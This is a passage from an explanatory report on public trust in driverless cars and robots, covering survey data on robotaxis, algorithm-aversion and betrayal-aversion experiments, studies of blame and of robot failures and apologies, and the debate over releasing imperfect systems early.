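In a smaller experiment by the same researchers, participants demanded much less of self-driving cars. The researchers asked 273 South Korean students about a taxi ride with either a human driver or a self-driving car as safe as the average driver. On a ten-point scale, willingness to ride averaged 6.1 for the human driver and 4.6 for the self-driving car. Another 120 students considered a self-driving taxi five times as safe as the average driver. Their willingness averaged 5.6, and the gap between that and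 the human driver's 6.1 could be due to chance, although they still reported more fear.

So a factor of five was roughly enough for one taxi ride, while answers to a question about national death rates gave a factor of 38 or more. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that few people have a feel for the difference between one death in a million and one in ten million. A taxi ride is much easier to imagine. Neither sample was nationally representative. The experiments are good evidence that people ask more of machines than of human drivers, but weak evidence for any particular safety target.

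### Better than the average driver

Americans also demand a high level of safety. In *How safe is safe enough?*, Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) report three studies with 4,566 people in total. In the first, they asked a nationally representative sample how safe a ride-hailing car would have to be for them to ride in it. Half considered a self-driving car, and the other half considered a human driver whose safety record the company had published. Only 11% said they would ride in a self-driving car that was 10% safer than the average driver, the level at which RAND researchers had argued for releasing such cars.

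The same people estimated what share of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did, and the median answer was 66%. People could not rate themselves worse than average on this scale, so the second study asked respondents to rank themselves among American drivers instead. The median respondent claimed to be safer than 76% of them, although only half can be safer than the median driver. Psychologists call this the better-than-average effect.

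In both studies, people who thought more highly of their own driving wanted a self-driving car to be safer. This is reasonable if they are right about their driving, since a very safe driver would gain nothing from a car only slightly safer than the average driver. But if most people overrate themselves, many will turn down a car that would protect them.

The third study tested whether correcting the bias would change how much safety people ask for. Shariff and colleagues recruited online workers on 22 May 2018 and told half of them about the better-than-average effect, using driving as one of the examples. Those people rated their own driving at the 61st percentile on average, compared with the 73rd for the other half. They also asked for less safety from human drivers, but the safety they asked for from self-driving cars did not differ by a statistically significant amount.

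This result weakens the explanation that people demand so much of machines because they overrate themselves. If that explanation were right, people who had just lowered their opinion of their own driving should have relaxed their demands. The original link may partly reflect how people answer surveys, because both questions used a slider from 0 to 100 and some people may favour high numbers.

A newer poll also suggests that people's high opinion of their own driving explains only a little of their distrust of driverless cars. In YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2026), a survey of 1,112 American citizens, 72% thought a car they drove themselves was safer to ride in than a driverless one, and 65% thought a car driven by an average person was safer than a driverless one. Some of the distrust may be algorithm aversion, a tendency to avoid algorithms even when they do better than people.

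### What people think now that robotaxis exist

Both sets of experiments came before robotaxis were a mass service. The Chinese results on deaths had appeared by 2019, and the third American study took place two months after an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg. Participants had to imagine a product that almost none of them had used, with no long safety record to consult.

Waymo now has such a record. By the company's own analysis, its rate of injury crashes is about 5.6 times lower than that of human drivers in the same areas. That exceeds the ratios for injuries that Liu and colleagues found in both countries, if we apply those ratios to the present crash rate. Yet only 7% of Americans in YouGov's May 2026 survey thought a driverless car was currently safer to ride in than one driven by an average person.

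People may not know about Waymo's record, or may not believe figures from the company that sells the rides. The question also covered driverless cars in general, and nobody yet knows whether Tesla's are safer than human drivers. But if people chose on safety alone, more than 7% would probably prefer a driverless car. The experiments measured how people react when a researcher tells them how safe a car is, whereas outside an experiment people first have to hear the figure and trust it.

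Other polls find similar reluctance. In a February 2026 Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 American adults, 71% expected to feel uncomfortable as passengers in a driverless car (Bishop, 2026, *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car*). In an undated YouGov poll, 78% of Americans would choose a taxi with a human driver if the price and convenience were the same, as would 85% of Britons in an equivalent YouGov poll. YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars* found Britons the most wary of the eight nationalities, with 73% uneasy about driverless cars.

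Opinion may be softening slightly. Puma's *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists* reports that the American Automobile Association (AAA), a motoring organisation, found in February 2025 that 13% of drivers would trust riding in a self-driving car, up from 9% a year earlier. Six in ten were still afraid. In YouGov's May 2026 survey, 21% expected widespread driverless cars to reduce deaths and injuries, compared with 16% and 18% in two earlier YouGov surveys. These changes are small, and the margin of error in the May survey alone was 3.9 percentage points.

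Living among robotaxis doesn't seem to make people trust them quickly. In Los Angeles County, where Waymo operates, only 5% of the 1,280 residents in a University of Southern California survey had recently used a driverless ride service, and most doubted that such services were safe (*USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars*, 2026). In a June 2026 Texas poll, 36% of people in Austin considered autonomous vehicles safe, compared with 25% in Dallas and 22% in Houston (FOX 4, *Poll: Texans support autonomous vehicles*, 2026). Tesla's robotaxis had been in Austin ten months longer than in the other two cities, so familiarity may have helped, but the cities differ in many other ways.

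### Does riding change people's minds?

People who have ridden in a driverless car are far more comfortable with riding in one. In Pew's survey, 40% of them said they would be extremely or very comfortable, compared with 5% of everyone else. Batur and Pendyala's *America meets the self-driving car* reports a similar gap from a survey of 8,567 American adults in February and March 2026. Of those who had ridden in one, 72% would be comfortable riding alone, compared with 21% of those who had not. These figures are higher than Pew's because they include people who chose "somewhat comfortable".

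Pew's figures can't show whether a ride reassures people, because people who were already comfortable were also more likely to take one. About 5% of adults had ridden in a robotaxi, and 40% of those riders were very comfortable, which makes two of every 100 adults. Among the rest, about five in every 100 were very comfortable. These figures would fit even if riding had no effect, as long as two of the about seven very comfortable people in every 100 adults had found a robotaxi to try. To measure the effect of riding, researchers would have to survey the same people before and after their first ride.

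Riders also differ from other people in ways unrelated to the ride itself. Batur and Pendyala found that 12.8% of adults aged 25 to 44 had ridden in a self-driving car, compared with 1.1% of those aged 65 and over. The share was 18.1% among people with graduate degrees. Younger and better-educated people were more comfortable with the technology in general.

Some respondents who said they had ridden in a driverless car may not have done so. Five per cent of American adults is about 13 million people. Even at its late-2026 pace, Waymo would need six months to give that many rides, and many of those would go to regular customers. A car can carry several passengers, which explains part of the difference, but some people may have counted a trip in a Tesla whose driver was supervising.

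Three in four people in Batur and Pendyala's survey wanted to be able to take over the car manually if something went wrong. People who have ridden in self-driving cars tend to trust them more, but they wanted this option as much as everyone else. Tesla's FSD (Supervised) has it, but the Cybercab doesn't.

### What happens to opinion after a crash

AAA surveyed American drivers before and after the Uber crash of March 2018. *Consumer Trust in Self-Driving Car Technology Has Made a Sudden U-Turn* (Korosec, 2018) reports that the share who were too afraid to ride in a self-driving car fell from 78% in early 2017 to 63% late that year. By April 2018 it was back up to 73%, as Shariff and colleagues note. It was still above 70% a year after the crash, according to *Most Drivers Remain Fearful of Autonomous Vehicles* (Automotive Fleet, 2019).

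| AAA survey | Drivers afraid to ride |
|---|---|
| Early 2017 | 78% |
| Late 2017 | 63% |
| April 2018, after the Uber crash | 73% |
| Early 2019 | Over 70% |
| Early 2022 | 55% |
| Early 2023 | 68% |
| February 2025 | About 60% |

The widely reported death in Uber's crash probably contributed to the ten-point rise in fear measured within months of it. But a driver also died in a Tesla on Autopilot that March, so the surveys can't isolate the effect of Uber's crash. Even after the rise, fear was lower in April 2018 than at the start of 2017, before either death.

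The sharpest rise in the table came later, when fear went from 55% to 68%, according to Carlist's *Self-Driving Technology Concerns On The Rise*. It had no similar trigger and came several months before a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. AAA's later surveys also counted people who were unsure, about a quarter of drivers in 2023, so the earlier and later figures may not be strictly comparable. Confusion over names may have contributed to the fear. In 2023, 22% of Americans expected systems with names like Autopilot to drive the car without supervision, according to Automotive Fleet's *Survey Reveals Increasing Fear of Self-Driving Cars*.

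No equally clear measurement exists around the Cruise crash or California's November 2026 order barring Waymo from freeways. The nearest evidence covers much of 2026, when Waymo recalled its software over floods and construction zones. YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal*, based on regular surveys about brands, found that Americans became more willing to consider using Waymo during the year even as their impression of the company declined. They may have become more willing because its service had reached their city.

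### What half a million rides a week show

A small minority is enough to support a large robotaxi business. If each Waymo customer took one ride a week, half a million weekly rides would require about 500,000 people, or roughly one American adult in 500. Pew found that 7% of adults, about 19 million people, would already be extremely or very comfortable riding in a driverless car, so ridership could grow many times over without any sceptics changing their minds.

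The rides are still better evidence about the people who take them than a survey answer is. Customers pay, and most could have called a human driver instead. But they are judging the whole service, not only its safety. A customer who likes a quiet car and a short wait may never have asked how often it crashes. When YouGov asked Americans about the advantages of a driverless taxi over one with a human driver, 45% chose not having to tip, 40% chose availability at all hours, and only 17% chose fewer accidents.

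The rides also do not show how much worse the cars could get before customers left. Waymo's riders have accepted cars with a low crash rate, and nobody has offered them the same service with a higher crash rate. To find their limit, a researcher would need to see how bookings responded to a known change in risk. Pausing freeway rides does not test this, because passengers can no longer choose to take them.

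Tesla's customers have accepted a different kind of risk. Anyone who drives regularly with FSD (Supervised) is likely to see it make mistakes, but owners can correct the software, choose the roads they use it on and switch it off. Their patience is weak evidence of how they would react to the same mistakes in a car with no controls. Tesla's 1.48 million active subscriptions also include people who paid years ago and can't easily get their money back.

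### People who did not choose to ride

Researchers on risk have long argued that people accept more danger from an activity they choose than from one that others impose on them. Bystanders might therefore be expected to worry more about driverless cars than passengers do. YouGov's May 2026 survey does not show this:

| Share who would feel very or somewhat safe | With human drivers | With driverless cars |
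|---|---|---|
| As a passenger | 81% | 29% |
| As a driver in the city | 69% | 31% |
| As a pedestrian in the city | 65% | 27% |

People would feel about as unsafe walking near driverless cars as riding in them, but the drop in perceived safety compared with human-driven cars is larger for passengers (52 points) than for pedestrians (38). Batur and Pendyala's survey also found little difference between the two situations, with 22% comfortable walking or cycling near a self-driving car and 25% comfortable riding alone in one. People may find it harder to hand over control than to share a street, or they may answer every question with their general opinion of the technology. Most have little experience of either situation.

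Nervous passengers can book a human driver, so ridership leaves out those who refuse to use driverless cars, but nervous pedestrians have to live with the cars or try to keep them out of the city. In YouGov's survey, 51% opposed allowing driverless taxis in their own city or town and 31% supported it, while 71% wanted more regulation. Around 80% of the Texans polled wanted companies to report every collision to the government. Three in four people in Batur and Pendyala's survey thought communities should have a say in how AI is used in transport, and riders were as likely to agree as non-riders.

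Some of this opposition reaches officials. *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) reports that San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, contacted the state government after Waymo's cars made traffic jams worse on 4 July 2026. The article also describes a passenger who was left helpless inside a Waymo while vandals attacked the car. That danger comes from the car having no driver rather than from its software.

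Vandalism is a poor guide to how many people object to self-driving cars. Police in Denver attribute about 30 eggings of Waymo cars since September 2026 to one man (Stumpf, *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months*). He also blocks the cars with his own and traps them with traffic cones. Waymo put the total cost at about $2,000, but prosecutors have not charged him because they found no damage (Tangermann, 2026, *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones*). In more serious attacks, people have set Waymos on fire during riots and slashed their tyres, and in July 2026 police in Los Angeles arrested a man after a bystander filmed an attack on one in East Hollywood (*LAPD Arrests Alleged Vandal of Hollywood Waymo*, 2026).

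Attackers may not be reacting to the cars' mistakes either. The Denver man's car is registered to a company that supplies vehicles to Lyft drivers, and Tangermann suggests that he may resent the competition, though his motive is unknown. When YouGov asked Americans about the disadvantages of driverless taxis, 59% chose job losses for human drivers, the same share as chose technical malfunctions. Safer software would not address the objection about jobs, and might strengthen it by helping the service grow.

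## Are people less forgiving of machines, and does it help if the machine learns?

People who watch an algorithm make mistakes often lose confidence in it faster than they would in a person, and many then choose the person even when the algorithm is more accurate. The effect is weaker among people who use an algorithm repeatedly, and can even reverse. Showing people that the algorithm is improving restores much of the lost trust. But in nearly all of these experiments, participants lost only a small bonus or a little time when a mistake was made, so the results are better evidence of how people would react to a robot's minor mistakes, such as fumbling a cup, than to serious ones, such as hurting a child.

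### Abandoning the better forecaster

*Algorithm Aversion* (2015), by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, gave this reaction its name and reports five studies with nearly 2,400 participants. In the first study, 361 people acted as business school admissions officers. They looked at real past students' applications and predicted how well each student had done, as a percentile of the class. A statistical model built on the same kinds of information also made predictions.

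Some participants first worked through 15 practice cases and saw how far their own predictions and the model's were from the truth. Others saw only the model's results, only their own, or neither. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's predictions or their own for ten more students. The bonus was a dollar for each prediction within five percentiles of the right answer.

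The model was far from perfect but better than the participants, missing by 23 percentiles on average in the practice cases while they missed by 27. People who had seen its results were less likely to choose it than people who hadn't, even though it would have earned them $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for their own predictions.

A gap of four percentiles is hard to notice over 15 students, so Dietvorst and colleagues also tried a task in which the model had a much larger advantage. They asked more than 1,400 people online to predict how US states ranked by number of airline passengers. The model's predictions were off by about four places and the participants' by more than eight. Again, people who had seen both sets of predictions and how they turned out were less likely to bet on the model than people who had never seen it perform. This was usually true even of those who had seen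 the model predict better, though in one of the four studies that checked this, the difference could have been due to chance.

People lost more confidence in the model after seeing its mistakes than they lost in themselves after seeing their own. In the first study, people who had seen no results rated their confidence in the model at an average of 3.04 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.49 among those who had seen the model's results. Average confidence in their own predictions was 2.70 among people who had seen no results and 2.47 among those who had seen their own, a difference that could be due to chance.

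Some of this loss of confidence is reasonable, because someone who expects a statistical model to be nearly perfect learns something important when it misses by 23 percentiles. Choosing a forecaster who misses by more is harder to defend. Pride explains part of that choice, since people were more willing to bet on the model when the alternative was a stranger's predictions instead of their own. But in that study too, seeing the model err made people less willing to bet on it.

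### When people prefer the algorithm

Other experiments have found the opposite preference. In six experiments reported in *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019), ordinary people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. The tasks included guessing someone's weight from a photograph and predicting the popularity of songs.

The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because Logg and colleagues asked people to use an algorithm's advice before seeing how well it performed, whereas Dietvorst and colleagues found aversion among people who had watched an algorithm fail. People may start with a high opinion of algorithms and so be more disappointed when one fails.

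The severity of the mistake also matters. *Understanding Algorithm Aversion* describes a series of experiments in which participants learned about an earlier error by an AI or a human forecaster. Their aversion to the AI weakened as its error got smaller, and eventually disappeared. When participants learned that both forecasters had made the same error, they did not abandon the AI, which suggests they were sensibly comparing the two records more than being biased against machines.

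The strongest challenge comes from Lin's *Revisiting the Cause of Algorithm Aversion*, which studied 221,000 decisions about insulin doses made outside the laboratory. Patients could follow an algorithm's advice or their own judgement. They used the algorithm less after it made a mistake, but their use increased by more after they made a mistake themselves. If both kinds of mistake were equally common, use of the algorithm would rise over time.

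Lin then ran a laboratory experiment to find out why this contradicted the earlier result. People's reactions to mistakes favoured the human when they made a single decision, as in the 2015 studies, but favoured the algorithm when they made repeated decisions. *Reducing algorithm aversion through experience* describes a similar change. Participants predicted whether a share price would rise or fall in each of 40 rounds, and could use an algorithm that was right 70% of the time. With feedback after every round, they came to use it more.

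The insulin data are especially valuable because a wrong dose can make a patient seriously ill. But patients who use a dosing algorithm have already accepted it to some degree, and they can ignore any dose that looks wrong. This makes them more like Tesla owners using FSD (Supervised) than like pedestrians. An owner sees hundreds of uneventful trips between mistakes, while someone who reads about a crash may know nothing else about the software. Lin's results suggest that the owner and the reader could react to the same error in opposite ways.

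People who distrust advice also tend to notice more apparent mistakes, which makes it hard to measure how a mistake affects trust. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) examines cases where an AI contradicted something a participant was almost sure of and the participant barely changed their mind. On the next task, participants changed their minds in response to the AI in 10.7% of cases, compared with 22.0% at other times. But when the researchers compared each participant only with themselves in other rounds, and adjusted for the recommendation and how far into the experiment they were, the gap shrank to less than one percentage point and could have been due to chance. Most of the original gap probably arose because sceptical participants had more of these cases, rather than because the apparent mistakes made people more sceptical.

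People are more tolerant of imperfect machines when they have some control over them. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, by the three researchers who named the effect, found that people were considerably more likely to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even if only slightly. Drivers using FSD (Supervised) have far more control than that.

Familiarity may also help. *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors* reports that people judged an algorithm's mistakes more harshly than a person's, but that this bias shrank or disappeared when researchers described algorithms as the usual way of making the decision. Sometimes participants then judged the human more harshly instead. If the same is true of driving, some of today's harshness towards robotaxis will fade once they are ordinary, even if the software doesn't change.

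### Does it help if people see the machine improve?

People who give up on a faulty algorithm may assume it will keep making the same mistake. In seven studies, Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022), in *How to overcome algorithm aversion*, found that consumers often avoided an algorithm's advice because they thought algorithms, unlike people, couldn't learn from mistakes. Telling them that the algorithm could learn made them more willing to trust and choose it.

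The best measurement of how much this helps comes from Berger, Adam and colleagues (2020), in *Watch Me Improve*. They asked 452 people to imagine managing a call centre and to estimate how many calls it would receive on a given day. Participants made eight practice estimates and then a ninth that affected their pay. For the ninth, they made an initial estimate, received advice from either an "industry expert" or "prediction software", and could revise their answer. Berger and colleagues measured how far people moved towards the advice:

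weight of advice = (revised estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

For example, someone who first guesses 5,000 calls, hears 6,000 from the adviser and settles on 5,400 has given the advice a weight of 40%.

Some participants had not seen the adviser's work before the ninth estimate. Others had watched the adviser through all eight practice rounds, and its accuracy either varied without a trend or improved each round.

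| What participants had seen of the adviser | Weight given to the human | Weight given to the software |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 58.0% | 74.6% |
| Errors with no improvement | 64.2% | 39.9% |
| Errors that kept getting smaller | 54.9% | 63.6% |

Seeing the software make mistakes without improving nearly halved its influence on people. When people saw it improve, its influence was about 24 percentage points higher than that of the software that didn't improve, but still slightly below that of software nobody had seen in action.

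People gave more weight to the improving software even though its overall record was worse. Its error fell from 12% to 4.5% and averaged 6.3%, while the other software averaged 5.5% and had the same 4.5% error in the last practice round. Their preference is reasonable if they expected the improvement to continue.

The evidence that people judge humans and machines differently is weaker than the evidence that visible learning helps the software. Participants gave the human who did not improve more weight than the equally inaccurate software, but the difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The benefit of visible learning for the software was statistically significant, but each group had only about 70 to 90 people, so the 24-point gain is a rough estimate.

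*Preventing algorithm aversion* (2025) reports that people used algorithms labelled as "learning" more than the same kind of algorithm without the label. Its five studies had 1,167 participants, who made financial or healthcare decisions for money. Once the advice became accurate enough, further improvement also increased use more for the labelled algorithms. A company could mislead people by putting the label on a product that has stopped improving.

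Tesla can reasonably describe FSD as a system that learns, since it has plainly improved since 2020. But the software in Berger's study improved in every round, while an update to FSD can make some of its driving worse. None of these experiments tested what happens when a system improves for months and then starts making an old mistake again. That might reduce people's tolerance more than if the system had never improved, because they were patient on the assumption that it was learning.

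The larger limitation is that the experiments involved only forecasts and advice. A wrong estimate of the day's calls hurt nobody, and participants could give the advice as little weight as they liked. The experiments are good evidence that visible learning makes people more willing to keep using an imperfect adviser, but much weaker evidence that it would make people forgive a machine for an injury.

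### When a safety device causes the harm

People react differently when something meant to protect them causes the harm it should prevent. A smoke alarm's faulty wiring might start a fire, or a vaccine might occasionally cause the disease it targets. Jonathan Koehler and Andrew Gershoff studied this reaction in *Betrayal Aversion* (2003).

Koehler and Gershoff asked people to choose between pairs of safety products. In each pair, one product gave better protection overall but carried a 0.01% risk of causing the harm it was meant to prevent. Most people chose the other product, even though it protected them less. When the researchers replaced that risk with an equal one that the product didn't cause, most people chose the product with better overall protection.

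A made-up example shows how much protection people can lose this way. Suppose 10,000 households have a fire. With the first of two alarms, 200 people die. With the second, better alarm, 100 people die because it fails to save them, and one dies because it started a fire. Someone who chooses the first alarm to avoid the death caused by the second accepts 99 more deaths overall.

The preference makes more sense outside an experiment. A smoke alarm that starts fires suggests a careless manufacturer, so a buyer may doubt that the true risk is as low as the stated one. In the experiment, though, people saw the exact risks, and most still preferred the more dangerous option.

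Betrayal aversion differs from algorithm aversion because it depends on what a product is for, and it can apply to products without software. Tesla and Waymo promote their systems as safer than human drivers, so a crash caused by the software may anger people more than an equally bad crash caused by a person. The same would apply to a robot that a family buys to keep an elderly parent from falling. A robot lawnmower isn't sold as a way to keep people safe, so people might judge it more like any other dangerous tool.

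Learning can make betrayals rarer, but it is unlikely to remove this reaction, because a risk of 0.01% was enough to make most people avoid the better product. A company that advertises its robot mainly as a safety device may therefore make its customers less forgiving when the robot hurts someone.

### Who gets the blame?

Experiments on blame come closer to the harms that matter most because they deal with deaths. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Edmond Awad and colleagues described imaginary crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. Each car had a main driver and a second driver that could intervene, and either could be a person or a machine.

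When only the person or only the machine made a mistake, participants blamed that one more. When both made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less. People seem to blame software less for an error when a person should have caught it. Awad and colleagues warned that juries might therefore be too lenient towards the makers of faulty systems.

FSD (Supervised) divides the work this way. The jury in *Benavides* also put most of the fault on the driver, although it awarded large punitive damages against Tesla.

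Later experiments found harsher reactions to machines. In 2022 Peng Liu and Yong Du compared people's reactions to imaginary crashes in partly automated cars, some caused by the human driver and some by the automation. When the automation caused the crash, people judged it more severely, put more blame on the automation and its makers, and thought the victim deserved more compensation. Liu and Du attributed part of the difference to stronger negative feelings about those crashes.

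In a 2021 study by Matija Franklin, Awad and David Lagnado, participants blamed both human drivers and self-driving cars less when a mistake was hard to avoid. But they blamed the self-driving cars more overall, including in situations they thought were harder for a machine.

People can blame a self-driving car even for a crash that somebody else caused. Julian De Freitas and colleagues described such crashes to participants in *Public Perception and Autonomous Vehicle Liability*. When the car that was not at fault was self-driving, participants were more likely to imagine how it might have avoided the crash or reduced the damage. They then held its maker more liable than they held a human driver or the maker of an ordinary car. A company could therefore be blamed for a collision like the first impact in the Cruise case, which a human driver caused.

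Together these experiments suggest that a company loses some protection from blame when it removes the supervising driver. Tesla can blame an inattentive driver after many FSD crashes, but a Cybercab has no driver. If a household robot breaks a window, people may blame the owner if the owner had agreed to watch it, but they will probably put most of the blame on the maker if it sold the robot as able to work alone.

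All of these participants read short descriptions of strangers' deaths in which the cause was already settled. Real cases begin with months of argument over what the software did, and grieving relatives may not divide blame the way online participants do.

### What happens after a robot fails

Researchers have also tested trust in physical robots, which people can see drop or misplace things. Violette, Wu and colleagues (*Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, 2026) showed 326 people videos of a robot arm that was supposed to put a plastic water bottle in a bin. Before each video, participants bet $2 of their pay on either the robot or a coin toss and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The bet and rating were combined into a score from −5 (very confident in the coin) to +5 (very confident in the robot).

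| What the robot did in the first video | Average change in score |
|---|---|
| Failed to pick up the bottle and pushed it instead | −3.4 |
| Froze before reaching the bottle | −2.5 |
| Put a marker pen in a mug | −1.7 |
| Put a stapler in the bin | −0.7 |
| Put a reusable thermos in the bin | +0.2 |
| Put the bottle in the bin | +1.3 |

People seemed to judge the robot more harshly for being clumsy than for smoothly doing the wrong job, although the statistical evidence for differences between the failures was weak. Of those who saw the robot throw away the thermos, 42% counted this as a success. People watching a robot may therefore overlook a mistake that costs its owner money but object to one that only wastes time.

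The robot regained most people's confidence by doing the job properly, without ever apologising. After two more videos in which it succeeded, 95% of all participants bet on it with at least moderate confidence. Those whose first video showed only a failure remained slightly less confident than the rest, at 3.9 against 4.6.

But a participant only had to think the robot was more likely to succeed than to fail, which is a very low standard for a machine that handles hot water or lifts a person. Someone could believe that a robot will succeed 19 times in 20 and still refuse to let it near a baby. Two successes may restore people's belief that the robot will probably succeed without making the risk acceptable to them.

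Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026), in *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, tested repeated robot failures in person. Each of 54 participants solved six shape puzzles with a one-armed robot, taking turns to place the pieces. The robot worked properly in the first puzzle, but the researchers made it fail in the second, fourth and sixth. Each time, it froze for 15 seconds, put a piece in the wrong place or failed to grip one. Some participants saw the same failure three times, and others saw one of each.

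Average trust fell from 6.7 to 5.7 on a seven-point scale after the first failure and changed little after that. There was no clear difference in trust between people who saw the same kind of failure each time and people who saw different kinds. People who saw a new kind of failure the second time rated the robot as less intelligent than people who saw a repeat did, but this difference was gone by the third failure.

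Admitting the failure helped more. The robot either carried on as if nothing had happened, apologised and said that something might have gone wrong, or apologised, named the problem and corrected the mistake if it had misplaced or dropped a piece. When it had misplaced or dropped a piece, people trusted it more if it acknowledged a problem. A vague admission did about as well as a full explanation with a repair, at least in a sample this small. After a freeze, neither kind of admission made a measurable difference, perhaps because the robot had already recovered by itself.

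Other studies are less encouraging about apologies. Esterwood and Robert tested apologies, denials, promises and explanations after repeated failures, and none fully restored trust. *When Robots Say No* (2025), which describes their work, suggests that the next failure may have come before trust had time to recover. *Oops*, by contrast, alternated puzzles with and without failures, so each failure followed a success. If trust did need more time, the number of successes between failures could matter more than what the robot says about them.

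*WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) reviews similar evidence that apologies, explanations and promises lose their effect as failures add up. Promises are especially risky, because trust falls further when a robot breaks one than when it offers a simpler response and then fails again. A robot whose shared software changes every few weeks can't guarantee that a failure won't happen again.

An apology may also make people feel better without changing what they are willing to do. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), participants worked with robots that delivered materials or gathered information. After a failure, an apology made them feel better about the interaction but only partly restored their belief in the robot's abilities. They became less willing to give it more work after as few as two errors. Optimistic participants weren't bothered by a single mistake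 and didn't care much about the apology, while pessimistic ones wanted to see the robot correct the mistake.

### From dropped pieces to injuries

None of these robots hurt anyone, and researchers could hardly allow one to. Tabatabaei and colleagues chose failures that posed no danger to people or objects. Even studies that compare mild and serious errors rely on simulation. In *Toward Study on the Effects of Robot's Humorous Apology on Human's Trust*, Kim, Cha and Jo (2026) plan to test apologies after both kinds of error in a simulated warehouse online. They expect, probably correctly, that a joke will help after a small mistake but will help less, or backfire, after a serious one.

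The findings probably apply to a home robot that spills, drops and occasionally breaks things. Its owner would use it repeatedly, see many successes between failures and have some control over it, all of which made people more tolerant in the experiments. Seeing the robot improve should help too. The owner's patience would still depend on what the robot broke, and nobody has measured how quickly trust returns after a robot destroys something valuable.

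Trust may never begin to recover after a robot injures someone. Violette's participants had to watch the robot's next two attempts, and seeing it succeed restored their trust. But a parent whose child has been hurt can switch the robot off and return it, and so never see any later successes. Other owners may still see their own robots work well, which could keep them as customers while people who only hear about the injury become more hostile.

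The results on betrayal and blame are a better guide to how people would react to injuries, because the people in those studies were thinking about serious harm. Those results give a robot's maker little reason to expect leniency, especially if it sold the robot as a protector or let it operate with nobody in charge. Showing that the software has since improved might reassure future customers, but the injured person's family could see the improvement as proof that the company had released the robot too soon.

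## Should an imperfect system be released early so that it can improve?

Early release is easy to defend when a system is already safer than the people it replaces, because it prevents harm from the first day. It is much harder to defend when the system starts out less safe and its maker is counting on later improvement, or when one bad crash could end the programme. Britain and the United Nations have chosen a careful, competent human driver as the minimum standard for driverless cars, though neither had brought it fully into force by December 2026. The United States has no such standard.

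### Musk's moral argument

Musk (2016) made the best-known case for early release in Tesla's *Master Plan, Part Deux*, published nine months after Autopilot reached customers. He wrote that Autopilot, "when used correctly", was already significantly safer than a person driving alone. He argued that holding it back to avoid bad publicity or lawsuits would be "morally reprehensible".

If Autopilot really was safer, a company that held it back only to protect its reputation would deserve criticism. But Musk offered little evidence that it was. He noted that American roads had one death every 89 million miles and that Autopilot would soon have covered more than twice that distance. By the rule of three, even 178 million miles without a death would only show that the death rate was below about one per 59 million miles, which is worse than the human average he quoted. Drivers also used Autopilot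 mainly on highways, where crashes are less frequent.

Musk was defending the release of a car that, in his view, drove at least as well as people. Owners had to switch Autopilot on and supervise it, and he said Tesla would keep calling it "beta", partly to discourage complacency, until it was about ten times safer than the average American vehicle. He expected worldwide regulatory approval of true self-driving to require some 6 billion miles of driving. Tesla was then learning from just over 3 million miles a day, so reaching that total would have taken five and a half years at the same rate. Owners had passed 6 billion miles on FSD (Supervised) by October 2025, but worldwide approval has not followed.

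### The cost of waiting

RAND's 2017 report *The Enemy of Good*, by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, estimates how many lives could be lost by waiting for driverless cars to become safer before selling them. It compares selling them once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer.

Kalra and Groves (2017), in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, explain the model they used. The user chooses when driverless cars arrive, how quickly they spread, how safe they are at first and later, and whether owners can upgrade cars they already have. The user also chooses how much total driving grows, whether driverless cars add to it, and how much safer ordinary cars become. Leaving out the extra travel, the core of the calculation for each year is:

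deaths avoided = D × s × (1 − r)

Here D is the number of road deaths without driverless cars, s is driverless cars' share of all miles driven, and r is their death rate divided by that of human drivers.

Kalra and Groves examined 500 possible futures. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes one in which the cars go on sale early and one in which they go on sale late:

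| | Early release | Late release |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at release | 10% safer than the average driver | Nearly perfect |
| Cars become nearly perfect | 2035 | By 2040 |
| Time to reach 80% of US miles | 40 years | 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

In this comparison, waiting results in about 520,000 more deaths. In the short term, early release saved more lives under nearly all the conditions that Kalra and Groves explored, according to a passage quoted in Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*. In the long term, waiting at best saved about as many lives as early release.

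Cars that are only 10% safer save very few of these lives. If they made up 5% of travel in a country with 37,000 road deaths a year, they would save about 185 people a year. If they made up 80% of travel and were 90% safer, they would save nearly 27,000. Early release saves more lives in the model mainly because people take decades to replace their cars, so releasing driverless cars sooner puts many more of them on the road by the time they are very safe.

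The result therefore depends heavily on how fast the cars improve and spread, and Kalra and Groves say their model predicts neither. Their estimates also leave out the chance that a crash turns the public against the technology. Kalra's conclusion was more moderate than the report's title, as she thought the right threshold was probably between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. RAND discloses that her spouse co-founded Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company, and says that neither he nor his employers influenced the work.

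### Who bears the risk?

Cyclists and pedestrians never agreed to share the road with unfinished software, but they never agreed to share it with human drivers either. Consumer Watchdog's *Self-Driving Cars Could Save Lives Even Before They’re Perfected, Report Says* quotes Kalra, who compared the cars to new drivers, whom society lets onto the road with "a fairly low threshold of performance" because they need practice. If the machine is safer than the driver it replaces, pedestrians who keep it off the road are worse off. No company could get every pedestrian's agreement, so a decision by elected representatives is probably the nearest substitute.

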